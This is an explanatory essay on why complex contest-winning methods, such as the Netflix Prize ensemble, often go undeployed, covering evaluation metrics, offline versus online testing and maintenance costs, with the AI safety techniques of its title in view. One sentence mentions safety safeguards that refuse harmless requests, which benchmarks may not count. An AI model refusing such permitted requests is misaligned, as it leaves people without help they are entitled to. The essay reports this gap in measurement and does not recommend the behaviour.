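# Why complex competition-winning methods often go undeployed, and what that means for AI safety techniques

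## What became of the Netflix Prize winner

In a public machine-learning contest, an organiser sets a prediction problem, releases data and ranks the entrants' methods by a single score. Companies, universities and government agencies hold these contests to find methods better than the ones they have. Many winning methods are never deployed, meaning that nobody runs and maintains them in a live product or service on real users' data. The best-known case is the Netflix Prize, which the American film-rental company Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix paid one million dollars for the winning method and left most of it unused, though it did use two models from an earlier prize-winning entry.

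A safety technique is a method meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Researchers usually report how well such a technique scores on a test set. The company that would run it must then decide, as Netflix did, whether the improvement justifies the effort of deploying and running it.

### How a prediction contest works

Prediction contests start from past cases whose outcomes the organiser already knows. Netflix had records of which customer gave which film how many stars, from one to five, and on what date. For the contest it drew a sample of these records, less than a tenth of the total, and released most of the sample as training data, to which entrants could fit their models. For the remaining cases in the sample it gave out the customer, the film and the date but kept back the stars. Entrants sent in their predictions of the missing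 stars, and a Netflix computer scored them by the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the predicted rating in case i, rᵢ is the true rating, and N is the number of cases. The result is a typical error in stars, so lower is better. Because the errors are squared, one miss by two stars counts as much as four misses by one star.

The hidden cases guarded against overfitting. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still predict new cases badly. Teams could also overfit to the leaderboard, the public ranking of entries, because each posted score revealed a little about the hidden answers and a team that submitted often enough could tune its method to them. Netflix therefore limited teams to one submission a day. It also split the hidden cases at random into two halves of about 1.4 million each,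 without revealing which cases were in which half (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). The leaderboard showed scores on one half, the quiz set. Netflix kept the scores on the other half, the test set, private and used them to decide the prizes.

The leading entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, from two to hundreds. Suppose a customer will give a film four stars, and one model predicts 3.4 while another predicts 4.4. Their average, 3.9, is closer than either. Had both models guessed too low, averaging would have helped much less, so the benefit depends on how far the errors agree. For two models with RMSEs of E₁ and E₂, the mean squared error of the plain average is

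(E₁² + E₂² + 2ρE₁E₂) / 4

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two equally good models with identical errors (ρ = 1) gain nothing from averaging. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the squared error falls by half. It follows that a poor model can earn a place in an ensemble if its errors are unusual. Sill (2010), in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an account by a member of the runner-up team, gives the example of a model based only on the day of the week. It predicted horribly by itself, but customers rated slightly more harshly on Mondays, and a blend whose other models ignored the day could improve noticeably by including it.

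A contest entry has to run only once, on a fixed dataset, and the entrant's work ends when the predictions are submitted. A deployed system also has to take in new data while serving customers, which a contest leaderboard doesn't measure. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), written by three contestants and Netflix's Jim Bennett, reports that Netflix was collecting about two million new ratings a day by 2009. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) describes how Netflix handled these demands. The company could compute recommendations in advance with almost any algorithm, but they became outdated as new data arrived. Computing them on request used the latest data but had to finish within a guaranteed response time, which left less room for computationally demanding algorithms.

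### The contest and its winners

Researchers had published many rival methods but had tested them only on data sets of a few million ratings. Netflix had about a thousand times as many ratings, and its small team would have needed a long time to test the methods at that scale. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, therefore suggested a contest, as Bell and colleagues recount.

On 2 October 2006 Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million for a method that cut the error of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set, so the prize required 0.8572 or less on the test set. In daily use Cinematch also drew on other information about customers, which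 improved its accuracy substantially. Feuerverger and colleagues note that Netflix left this information out when it computed the contest figures. A 10% gain over the contest baseline was therefore a smaller gain over the system customers were using.

After a year the leading team was BellKor, made up of Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, then all at AT&T Labs. It had cut Cinematch's error by 8.43%, to 0.8712 on the quiz set, and reported more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix paid it a $50,000 Progress Prize, a yearly award that obliged the winner to publish its method. The entry combined 107 sets of predictions in a sum weighted by linear regression. *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), a blog summary of the team's paper, lists 30 from matrix factorisation, 16 from restricted Boltzmann machines, 18 from nearest-neighbour models and the rest from regressions, combinations and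 other variants. The team had used them all mainly for convenience, having accumulated them over the year, and believed that "far fewer results are really necessary". A blend of three reached an error of 0.8793, and a blend of eleven improved on Cinematch by 8%.

Greg Linden, in *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), found the method hard to explain, likely to overfit and perhaps difficult to apply to other recommendation problems. The worry about overfitting proved unfounded within the contest. BellKor's entry scored 0.8723 on the test set, 0.0011 worse than on the quiz set, and Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the leaderboard, showed the same difference. The test set could not show whether the method would work on other problems, because it came from the same years and the same customers.

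Progress slowed from there. BellKor joined the Austrian pair BigChaos to win the 2008 Progress Prize, and the two teams then merged with Pragmatic Theory, two engineers from Quebec, to pass the 10% mark in June 2009. Their entry, under the name BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement, on the test set, which determined the winner. The Ensemble, a coalition of about 30 rivals, also scored 0.8567 on the test set but lost because it had submitted 20 minutes later.

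The winning entry was far more complex than the 2007 one. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) documents part of it. The three teams combined about 800 sets of predictions, many of which were already blends. One blending method picked four predictors at random, joined them with a small neural network, repeated this 1,200 times and blended the results again. For each of ten predictors, BigChaos trained 34 models because it had a cluster of 34 machines. It also stopped tuning models for their own accuracy. Instead, it trained them one after another and ended each training run when the blend with all earlier models was best. This often left the individual model worse than it could have been, and anyone who used that model outside the ensemble would have had one tuned to complement models that were no longer there.

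The final weights depended on the leaderboard itself. To weight its predictions by regression, a team needs to know how each set x relates to the true ratings y, which Netflix was hiding. The winners recovered this from an identity:

Σxy = ½ ( Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)² )

Contestants could compute Σx² from their own predictions and estimate Σy² from the known variance of the quiz ratings. The sum of squared errors, Σ(x − y)², is the squared RMSE that Netflix had posted for those predictions, times the number of cases. A company that has the true ratings doesn't need this step, so some of the skill that won the contest went into solving a problem that only contestants had.

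### How much two models achieved

Matrix factorisation is one of two models in the 2007 entry that matter for what followed. It describes each customer and each film by a list of numbers, typically 20 to 40, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. One number might measure how romantic a film is, and the matching number how much a customer likes romance. Nobody assigns these meanings. The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary numbers, takes the known ratings one at a time and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. With 40 numbers per list, the model needs about 20 million numbers to cover the contest's customers and films, and each prediction takes 40 multiplications. A contestant using the alias Simon Funk popularised the approach early on by publishing his procedure, which needed only a short program.

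A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network with two layers. The visible layer holds a customer's ratings, and the hidden layer has units that switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on those ratings. Connections run between the layers but not within them, hence "restricted". To predict a customer's rating for a film, the network calculates the probability that each hidden unit is on, then uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each number of stars is. *Netflix Prize*, Iain Murray's course notes at the University of Edinburgh, reports that these machines did not beat well-tuned factorisation, but that averaging their predictions with those from factorisation did better than either method alone because the two made different mistakes.

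Netflix later reported error scores of 0.8914 for matrix factorisation, 0.8990 for the restricted Boltzmann machine and 0.88 for a linear blend of the two, but did not name the data set. The first score equals Funk's on the quiz set, and a Toronto team's blend of the same two kinds of model reached 0.8787 on the leaderboard, so it makes sense to compare Netflix's figures with quiz-set scores. The table compares each method's score with Cinematch's 0.9514, and its reduction in error with the winner's total reduction of 0.0960.

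| Method | RMSE | Scored on | Reduction from Cinematch | Share of the winner's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | not stated | 5.5% | 55% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | quiz set | 6.3% | 63% |
| Blend of these two | 0.88 | not stated | 7.5% | 74% |
| BellKor 2007, 107 results | 0.8712 | quiz set | 8.4% | 84% |
| Progress Prize 2008 | 0.8616 | quiz set | 9.4% | 94% |
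| Winner 2009, about 800 results | 0.8554 | quiz set | 10.1% | 100% |

Two models thus achieved about three quarters of the prize-winning gain. The share would be 76% if the 0.88 came from the test set instead, so it hardly matters that the figure is unlabeled. Adding the second model to the first lowered the error by 0.0114, while going from those two to BellKor's full 107 lowered it by only another 0.0088.

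The formula for averages also shows that two models need to disagree only slightly for blending to help. If the blend weighted both models equally, an RMSE of 0.88 implies that their errors had a correlation of about 0.93. Nearly all of the error was common to both, and much of it was probably impossible for any model to remove, since people do not rate consistently. Amatriain points out that this natural variability limits accuracy, that the limit was fairly close to the prize threshold, and that this may be why the last small improvements took so much effort.

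The number of models in a blend can understate or overstate the complexity needed to reach a given accuracy. Töscher and colleagues report that 18 results were enough to improve by more than 10% on the quiz set, but 11 of the 18 were themselves blends of many others. By contrast, Pragmatic Theory built one integrated model that scored 0.8713, practically the same as BellKor's 107 results. Sill describes this as working backwards from a blend, using it to learn which effects a single model should include. Distillation also produces a single model, but does so by training a small one to imitate an ensemble.

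### What Netflix put into production

The models that Netflix adopted came from the 2007 entry, two years before anyone won the main prize. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), writing from inside the company in *Netflix Recommendations*, report that BellKor handed over its source code and Netflix looked at the two best-performing algorithms in the ensemble, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Neither was ready for use. The contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms could not adapt as customers added new ratings.

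Both shortcomings came from the contest's design. Netflix chose a dataset that would just fit in a typical laptop's main memory, so that almost anyone could compete, and never changed it after release. Entrants therefore had no reason to solve the problems of size and updating. Netflix's engineers solved them afterwards and put both algorithms into production, and in 2012 both were still part of the recommendation engine. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) confirms that algorithms from the competition were still predicting ratings in production in 2015.

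Netflix did not deploy the 2009 ensemble. It tested some of the ensemble's new methods on stored data and judged that the additional accuracy did not justify the engineering effort of bringing them into production. It published neither the gain it measured nor its estimate of the effort, so outsiders can only roughly compare the two. By the contest's figures, the winner's typical error was 0.0246 stars lower than the two-model blend's, or about a fortieth of a star. To get that improvement, Netflix would have had to do for hundreds of interlocking models the engineering work it had just done for two.

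Bell and colleagues, most of whom were on the winning team, had anticipated this a few months before the contest ended. They defended ensembles as collections of simple parts that were easy to code and fast to run. But they also wrote that using many methods helped achieve the small improvements that win competitions, while a few well-chosen methods were enough to build an excellent system. The contestants and the company therefore disagreed less than the outcome suggests. Even if each part is simple, a system of 800 interdependent parts is hard to build and run.

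Netflix's shift from DVDs to streaming was another reason the winning method went undeployed. The company had launched its streaming service in 2007, one year into the contest, and by early 2012 it had more than 23 million subscribers in 47 countries. DVD customers chose carefully, days before watching, because an exchange took more than a day, and Netflix got no data on their viewing. Streaming customers wanted something to watch at once and could sample several titles, and Netflix could see whether they finished. Predicted ratings became one of many inputs to its recommendations. They were a poor guide by themselves because ranking by them can favour titles that are too niche, as Amatriain and Basilico explain in the second part of their post. By 2015 the predicted rating was one of several facts that Netflix might display beside a title, while other algorithms chose and ordered the titles.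 Netflix's help page lists the time of day, the device and how long a member watched a title among the signals its recommendations use.

Both reasons applied at the same time, and Netflix's account does not separate them. A company that still relied on DVDs and star ratings might have placed more value on improving accuracy by the last fortieth of a star. The case is good evidence that a winning ensemble may not be worth the engineering effort, but weaker evidence that Netflix decided on running cost alone.

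### The common story, and what the prize was worth

Netflix never deployed the full ensemble that won its million-dollar prize, but the contest supplied two algorithms that accounted for most of the measurable gain and stayed in service for years. Many people remember only that Netflix paid the money and used nothing. Techdirt's April 2012 article, *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, gives that impression in its headline, which is accurate only about the final ensemble. The article's text does quote the passage about the two models in production.

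Netflix may have adopted more than these two methods, but the evidence is less specific. In the spring of 2009 Bell and colleagues reported that the company was testing an improved algorithm that included BellKor's discoveries. Sill wrote a year later that Netflix had incorporated many, though not all, of the winning solution's techniques and had since seen customer loyalty rise. He did not work at Netflix and gave no figures. His statement fits Netflix's later account better than it may seem to, because the winning ensemble also contained matrix factorisation and restricted Boltzmann machines, so a company that ran both could truthfully claim to use techniques from the winner.

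*Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009) reported from the award ceremony that Hastings thought Netflix had got much more than its money's worth. He also estimated that the winning approach should make recommendations twice as good, but he gave no measurement, and Netflix's own tests did not support the estimate. His claim about value for money is easier to defend. BellKor received $50,000 for over 2,000 hours of work, which is less than $25 an hour, and AT&T was paying the salaries of Bell and Volinsky, who spent company time on the problem. For that $50,000, Netflix received working code for the two algorithms it went on to use. The million-dollar prize bought much less that Netflix could run, but its size may have attracted many of the more than 50,000 people who entered.

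However, the contest also created a privacy problem that nobody had planned for. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an outsider could identify some of the anonymous customers, for instance by matching their ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Some of the people affected took legal action. On the day of the award, Hastings had announced a second million-dollar contest, which would focus on customers who don't rate anything and use data on what they had watched instead of star ratings. Netflix cancelled it for fear of the legal consequences.

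## Check whether the contest score measures what the deployer needs

Netflix ranked entries by how closely they predicted star ratings, but its customers saw a list of suggested films, and few looked far down it. A method can predict ratings more accurately and still recommend worse films. Before looking at cost, a company considering a winning method should therefore ask whether a better score would mean a better product.

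### Rating error and the top of the list

Suppose a customer would rate five films at five, four, three, two and one stars. Model X predicts three of the ratings exactly but badly overrates the three-star film. Model Y's predictions are all close to three stars.

| Film | True rating | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| B | 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
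| E | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| RMSE | | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Film listed first | | C (3 stars) | A (5 stars) |

Model X would win a contest scored by RMSE, even though it ranks a mediocre film first and Model Y, which has a much larger error, ranks every film correctly. RMSE gives an error on a film nobody will be shown the same weight as an error on the top film.

Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, found that the same thing happens with real ratings. Koren had been on the team that won the Netflix Prize. The three researchers used Netflix's contest data and MovieLens, a smaller public collection of film ratings. For each five-star rating they held back, they picked 1,000 random films the customer had not rated and had each algorithm rank all 1,001. They counted a hit if the five-star film came in the top ten.

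*Recommender Algorithms*, a student paper by Naranjo on the same experiment, gives figures for MovieLens. A list of the most-rated films, identical for every customer, scored a hit 29% of the time. An elaborate form of matrix factorisation, with a respectable RMSE of 0.9000 on the Netflix data, scored 28%. The best method, PureSVD, scored 52%. It is a plain factorisation that treats every missing rating as a zero. Its outputs therefore aren't star ratings and have no meaningful RMSE, so the Netflix Prize had no way to reward it.

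The test has weaknesses of its own. The customer might have loved some of the 1,000 random films, and because people mostly rate well-known films, the test favours algorithms that recommend them. When the researchers left out the most popular titles, the popularity list's hit rate fell sharply, while PureSVD stayed ahead.

A contest can also compute RMSE only for films that customers have rated, whereas a live recommender has to choose from the whole catalogue. People tend to watch and rate films they expect to like, so the films a customer has not rated differ systematically from the rated ones.

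### Offline scores against online tests

Hit rates and RMSE are offline scores, meaning researchers compute them on stored data. In an online test, a company gives different versions of a live product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. Companies that run many such tests can check whether their offline scores predicted the results.

Booking.com, the travel website, published one such comparison in a 2019 paper by Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez about some 150 models it had deployed. The company judges a model by its effect on business measures such as conversion, the share of visitors who book. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the paper, reports that machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects, but that improving a model's offline performance did not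 necessarily bring further gains.

The evidence was 23 comparisons, each between a model already in use and a proposed successor. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1, or practically none, between the offline gain and the business gain. With so few comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.44 to 0.26, so a modest positive relationship remains possible. Each existing model had also proved its value in an earlier trial, so the easy gains were probably gone. The result is a warning about small improvements to a system that already works, and is weaker evidence about a first model.

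The Booking.com team offered several explanations. A product may have no more value to extract, even with better predictions. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle customers. In other cases, the model optimized a stand-in for the real goal too well. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but having so many near-identical options led fewer visitors to book.

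Another explanation is that two good models mostly agree. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides on the paper. The current model is right 80% of the time, and a new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new mistakes in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the models differ in only 15% of cases, so users in the other cases see no change. Booking.com therefore restricts such comparisons to the cases where the two models disagree. This removes much of the noise but leaves fewer users to test on as the models improve.

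Netflix had a similar experience when it adopted deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that these networks at first did no better than well-tuned simple methods, but outperformed them once the engineers added other kinds of data. Giving one model the exact time of each viewing, instead of sorting times into categories such as days, improved its offline ranking score by more than 30 percentage points. But when Netflix tested its deep-learning models on members, large offline gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one.

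Netflix wants members to be satisfied over the long term, which is hard to measure, so it trains models to predict plays or clicks. A simple model may predict plays only roughly and still serve members reasonably well. A more powerful model predicts plays and clicks more accurately, including those that have nothing to do with satisfaction. The stored data are also skewed because they record how members responded to the old system's recommendations. A title that the old system rarely showed has few plays, so a new model can score worse for recommending it even if members would have enjoyed it.

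The engineers eventually brought the offline and online measures closer together. They revised their offline metrics after each round of online tests, added a little randomness to what members saw so that the data depended less on the old system, and trained their models on titles that members had found by searching. Deep learning then produced large gains on both measures. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations raised total viewing and moved some of it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

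The best evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Amazon. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. Online, they merged both models' results into a single list and counted how many units customers bought from each model's results. Offline, they scored the same models with 36 metrics on about two million stored queries. They measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the model whose results led to more sales. Guessing would be right half the time.

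Metrics based on what customers had bought were right for 90% to 94% of the pairs, and for up to 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in sales. Metrics based on an estimate of how likely each product was to sell when shown, corrected for its position on the page, were right for only 62% to 75% of all pairs. The correction seems like an improvement in theory, and a contest organiser could easily have chosen a metric that used it.

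Amazon's and Booking.com's results are compatible. Wang and colleagues asked only which model was better, whereas Booking.com asked whether a larger offline gain brought a larger business gain. Most of Amazon's pairs of models also differed clearly in sales, and its best metrics counted purchases, as the online test did. An offline score is most trustworthy under those conditions. Contest scores seldom meet them, because organisers have to pick something they can compute from data they can release.

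### What a leaderboard leaves out

Even a score that measures the right kind of accuracy leaves out everything else a deployer needs. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky made this criticism of language-processing leaderboards in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), using the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. Leaderboards rank models only by accuracy, but larger models cost users more to run and slower ones keep them waiting. Users may also care whether a model works equally well for everyone. A very inefficient model is therefore worth less to them, even though its leaderboard rank is no lower.

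A weighted sum is the simplest way to write a user's utility:

U = a − w₁t − w₂m − w₃g

Here a is accuracy in per cent, t is the response time in tenths of a second, m is the memory the model needs in gigabytes, and g is the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups of people it serves best and worst. Each weight is the amount of accuracy the user would give up to reduce the corresponding variable (t, m or g) by one unit. On a leaderboard, all three weights are zero.

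Take two invented entries. Entry 1 is 91% accurate, responds in 0.8 seconds, needs 12 gigabytes and has a gap of 6 points. Entry 2 is 89.5% accurate, responds in 0.1 seconds, needs 1 gigabyte and has a gap of 4 points. For a company with a live website, the weights might be 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2:

U₁ = 91 − 2.4 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 86.8

U₂ = 89.5 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.8 = 88.35

Entry 2 is the better choice for the website, even though Entry 1 wins the contest. A company that processes documents overnight doesn't need fast responses, so it can set w₁ to zero. Entry 1 then leads again, 89.2 to 88.65. Because no single ranking suits both companies, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked leaderboards to publish figures such as model size, energy use and response time, which would let users apply their own weights.

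A company can measure some of these weights. Booking.com deliberately slowed its site for some visitors and found that increasing latency, the time a user waits for a response, by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A model that slows the site that much benefits the company only if its predictions gain more bookings than the delay loses. The company's trials can include a third group of users for whom the site never runs the model, which helps separate the harm done by the delay from the value of the predictions.

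The value of fairness is harder to estimate, since an unfair model often harms people who have no say in choosing it. Safety benchmarks can similarly overlook a safeguard's drawbacks, for instance by counting the harmful requests it blocks but not the harmless ones it refuses.

### When the winning margin is noise

The top two entries may also be equally good. Suppose two methods classify 1,000 test images. Method A is right on 30 that B gets wrong, and B is right on 20 that A gets wrong, so A leads by one percentage point. Only those 50 images affect the lead, and its standard error is about √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 points. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about one time in six. With 100,000 images and the same proportions, the lead would be 14 standard errors, too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

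More entrants make the problem worse. If 50 methods were all truly 90% accurate and made independent errors on 1,000 images, the top score would average about 92%. Real entries tend to fail on the same difficult images, which narrows the spread of scores, but the winner's score is still likely to overstate its accuracy.

Medical imaging researchers have studied this problem the most. In *Why Rankings of Biomedical Image Analysis Competitions Should Be Interpreted with Care* (2018), Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues examined 150 contests. In these contests, algorithms perform tasks such as outlining a tumour on a scan, and the organisers compare the results with outlines drawn by experts. The researchers found that rankings often depended on which test cases the organisers used, which expert had drawn the outlines and how the many scores were combined into one ranking.

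The same scores can produce different winners under different ranking rules. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three scans, and method B scores 0.8 on each. If the organiser averages the scores, B wins by 0.8 to 0.7. If the organiser ranks the methods on each scan and averages the ranks, A wins because it came first on two of the three. A hospital would probably prefer B, since a score of 0.3 may mean a missed tumour, but the contest may use the rule that favours A.

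The problem persists in research papers, where authors compare their own method with earlier ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that a claimed improvement was not real. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and in 53% of those on outlining structures. The published results therefore often could not rule out chance, though this doesn't mean that most of the claims are false.

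Statistical significance doesn't show whether a margin matters, either. It shows only that a lead is likely to recur on similar test data. At Amazon, more than 96% of model pairs differed significantly on the metrics based on estimated purchase probability, generally a slightly higher share than on the metrics based on actual purchases. Yet the probability-based metrics were much worse at predicting which model would sell more.

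### The case for a simple fixed score

Contest organisers have good reasons to keep the score simple. A computer can mark a file of predictions in seconds, which let Netflix accept entries from thousands of teams. To score response time or memory as well, an organiser would have to run every team's code on the same hardware and decide how much weight to give each measure. As the two invented companies show, any choice of weights would be wrong for somebody. Online tests could not replace the score. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can run only a limited number of them, because each one needs a lot of user feedback and risks giving people a worse product.

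A fixed score set by an outsider also keeps researchers from fooling themselves about how well their methods work. *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?* (Jannach, Moreira and Oldridge, 2020) notes that academic researchers usually choose their own data, metrics and rival methods, and may tune the rivals less carefully than their own. Deep learning almost always won in published papers, but in the yearly contest of the main recommender-systems conference, only one of the top five entries from 2017 to 2019 relied on deep learning alone.

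But that contest may have undervalued deep learning, so a deployer who looked only at the winners could have missed a useful method. Google, Alibaba and other large companies had already deployed deep learning, and Google had reported a 3.9% gain over a simpler model in an online test. Jannach and colleagues suggest that contest data, which often cover only a few weeks, may contain too little information about each user for deep learning's advantage to appear.

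The defence of simple scores therefore holds for the organiser, who wants many people to search for good methods, but the deployer still needs to test the methods they find. An organiser can easily help by limiting running time, or by publishing each method's size and speed beside its score without using them to rank.

### Questions to ask of a score

- What does the score count, and how far is that from the result the deployer wants? Clicks are further from bookings than purchases are from sales.
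- Which cases could the organiser score, and which will the method meet that had no recorded answer?
- Has anyone compared earlier gains on this score with results from real users? If so, did the score predict only which method was better, or also by how much?
- How much accuracy would the deployer give up for a faster, smaller or fairer method, and does the winner still lead after that adjustment?
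- Does the winner stay first if someone resamples the test cases, changes the averaging rule or asks another expert for the reference answers?
- Could a method raise its score in a way that users would dislike, as the model that recommended near-identical hotels did?

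## Add up the costs of running and maintaining the method

A method whose score measures the right thing still has to be affordable. Its cost for a year in service is roughly

yearly cost = N × c + R × t + S + B / Y

N is the number of requests per year, and c is the computing cost of answering one. R is the number of times per year the company retrains the method on new data, and t is the cost of each retraining. S is the pay of the staff who monitor and repair it. B is the one-off cost of turning research code into a reliable service, which Netflix paid when it rebuilt two contest models. Y is the number of years the service lasts. The formula omits latency because latency reduces the method's benefit rather than adding to its cost, as when Booking.com lost bookings because its pages were slower.

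A contest entrant runs the finished method only once, and so avoids most of the work and expense of running and maintaining it. The entrant therefore has reason to add another model whenever it improves the score at all.

### What a stack of 75 models would cost to serve

In April 2025, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran one on predicting how many minutes a user would listen to a podcast episode. The winner, Chris Deotte, combined 75 models chosen from 500 experiments. He used stacking, which trains further models to combine the first models' predictions instead of simply averaging them. He explains the method in *Grandmaster Pro Tip*, a post on the chip maker NVIDIA's developer site that also promotes the company's software.

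1. **Train many different models (Level 1).** Deotte used decision trees, neural networks and other types, and also varied what they predicted. Listening time was roughly 0.72 times the episode's length, so some models predicted the minutes directly, others the ratio of minutes to length, and others the departure from that straight line. A further group filled in the episode length, which was missing from 12% of the rows.
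2. **Make predictions for rows each model has not seen.** With five folds, the entrant splits the training rows into five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every row has a prediction. Without this step, the next level would learn to trust whichever models had memorised the answers.
3. **Choose which models to keep.** Forward selection adds models one at a time, keeping those that improve the combined result.
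4. **Train new models on the predictions (Level 2).** Their inputs are the Level 1 predictions, and may include some of the original data and the average and spread of the predictions. They can learn, for example, to rely on different models when the episode length is missing. Deotte recommends one set of decision trees and one neural network.
5. **Average the Level 2 outputs (Level 3).** The weighted average is the final prediction.

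The stack's RMSE on the private leaderboard was 11.44 minutes. Deotte gives no score for the best single model, so the benefit of the other 74 is unknown, but we can roughly estimate how much computing they require. Suppose a podcast company needs a million predictions a day, every model takes 5 milliseconds of processor time per prediction, and Level 2 has two models. Suppose also that the company uses five folds and then trains each Level 1 model once more on all the data for the live service.

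| | One model | The stack |
|---|---|---|
| Models run per prediction | 1 | 77 |
| Processor time per day | 1.4 hours | 107 hours |
| Delay if the models run in turn | 5 ms | 385 ms |
| Training runs per update | 1 | 452 |

A 77-fold increase in running costs can be trivial or prohibitive, depending on what one model costs. At five cents per processor hour, the single model would cost about $25 a year to run and the stack about $2,000. Few companies would reject a useful improvement to save that difference. But if each model were a large neural network that cost one cent per request, the daily bill would rise from $10,000 to $770,000.

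The company could shorten the delay by running the Level 1 models in parallel on separate processors. Each prediction would then wait for the slowest of the 75. If each model is slow on 1% of requests, independently of the others, at least one will be slow on 53% of requests. The company could predict without the late models' outputs, but the Level 2 models would then need training to cope with missing inputs.

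### Why upkeep grows faster than the number of parts

For small models like these, engineers' time is likely to cost more than computing. Programmers use the term technical debt for the future work that a quick solution creates. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning is especially prone to technical debt, partly because "changing anything changes everything".

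In ordinary software, a programmer can often rewrite one part without touching the rest, provided its outputs stay the same. The inputs to a trained model can't be changed independently like this, because the model learns how much weight to give each one in light of all the others. Suppose an update to the podcast app makes it record episode lengths slightly differently. The Level 1 models that use the length now give different predictions. The Level 2 models learned from the old predictions, so they combine the new ones badly, and the Level 3 weights may no longer suit the Level 2 models. The engineers have to retrain and test the whole stack because one column changed.

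The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of models. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, so two models have 1 pair, 75 have 2,775, and the 800 sets of predictions that won the Netflix Prize have 319,600. Most pairs may never cause trouble, but engineers don't know in advance which ones will.

Sculley and colleagues pointed out that improving one model in an ensemble can make the ensemble worse. If two models each have an RMSE of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an RMSE of 0.87, by the formula given earlier. Suppose an engineer then improves one model's RMSE to 0.95. An engineer who tested only that model would approve the change, but it also makes the model more like the other, and the correlation rises to 0.8. The RMSE of the average worsens to 0.93, and even the best possible weights only bring it down to 0.92.

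Sculley and colleagues described their experience at Google and did not measure how fast maintenance work grows. Their argument also applies to a single model with many inputs, so replacing an ensemble with one model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### What engineers keep simple

Engineers elsewhere seem to have drawn a similar lesson. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 people responsible for models in live products, in fields from banking to autonomous vehicles. They preferred simple ideas, even when this meant maintaining several versions of a model. When a model's data changed, they just retrained it on fresh data rather than using the advanced techniques researchers have developed for keeping it accurate. When a live model misbehaved, several switched to an older or simpler version, and some added handwritten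 rules to block bad outputs.

Several also looked for better data before trying a better model. One explained that keeping the model fixed made each experiment faster, and that the improvement usually came from the data anyway. Contest entrants often can't look for better data, because the organiser gives everyone the same data.

Small gains could also disappear before a change reached all users. Many companies release a change in stages, testing it on stored data, then on perhaps 1% of traffic and then more widely. Three of the engineers said that gains typically shrank at the later stages, so one of them pursued only the ideas with the largest initial gains. Another said the whole process could take several months. A stack that only slightly beats a single model would be a poor candidate for such a process.

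Shankar and colleagues also dispute the common complaint that 90% of models never reach production. Engineers try many ideas because most will fail, so a large number of discarded models can be a sign that the process works. They lose money when they find out late that an idea doesn't work. The researchers recruited a small sample in 2021 and 2022 through their own contacts and online forums for people who run such systems. The study shows how some experienced engineers think, but not how common each practice is.

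### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

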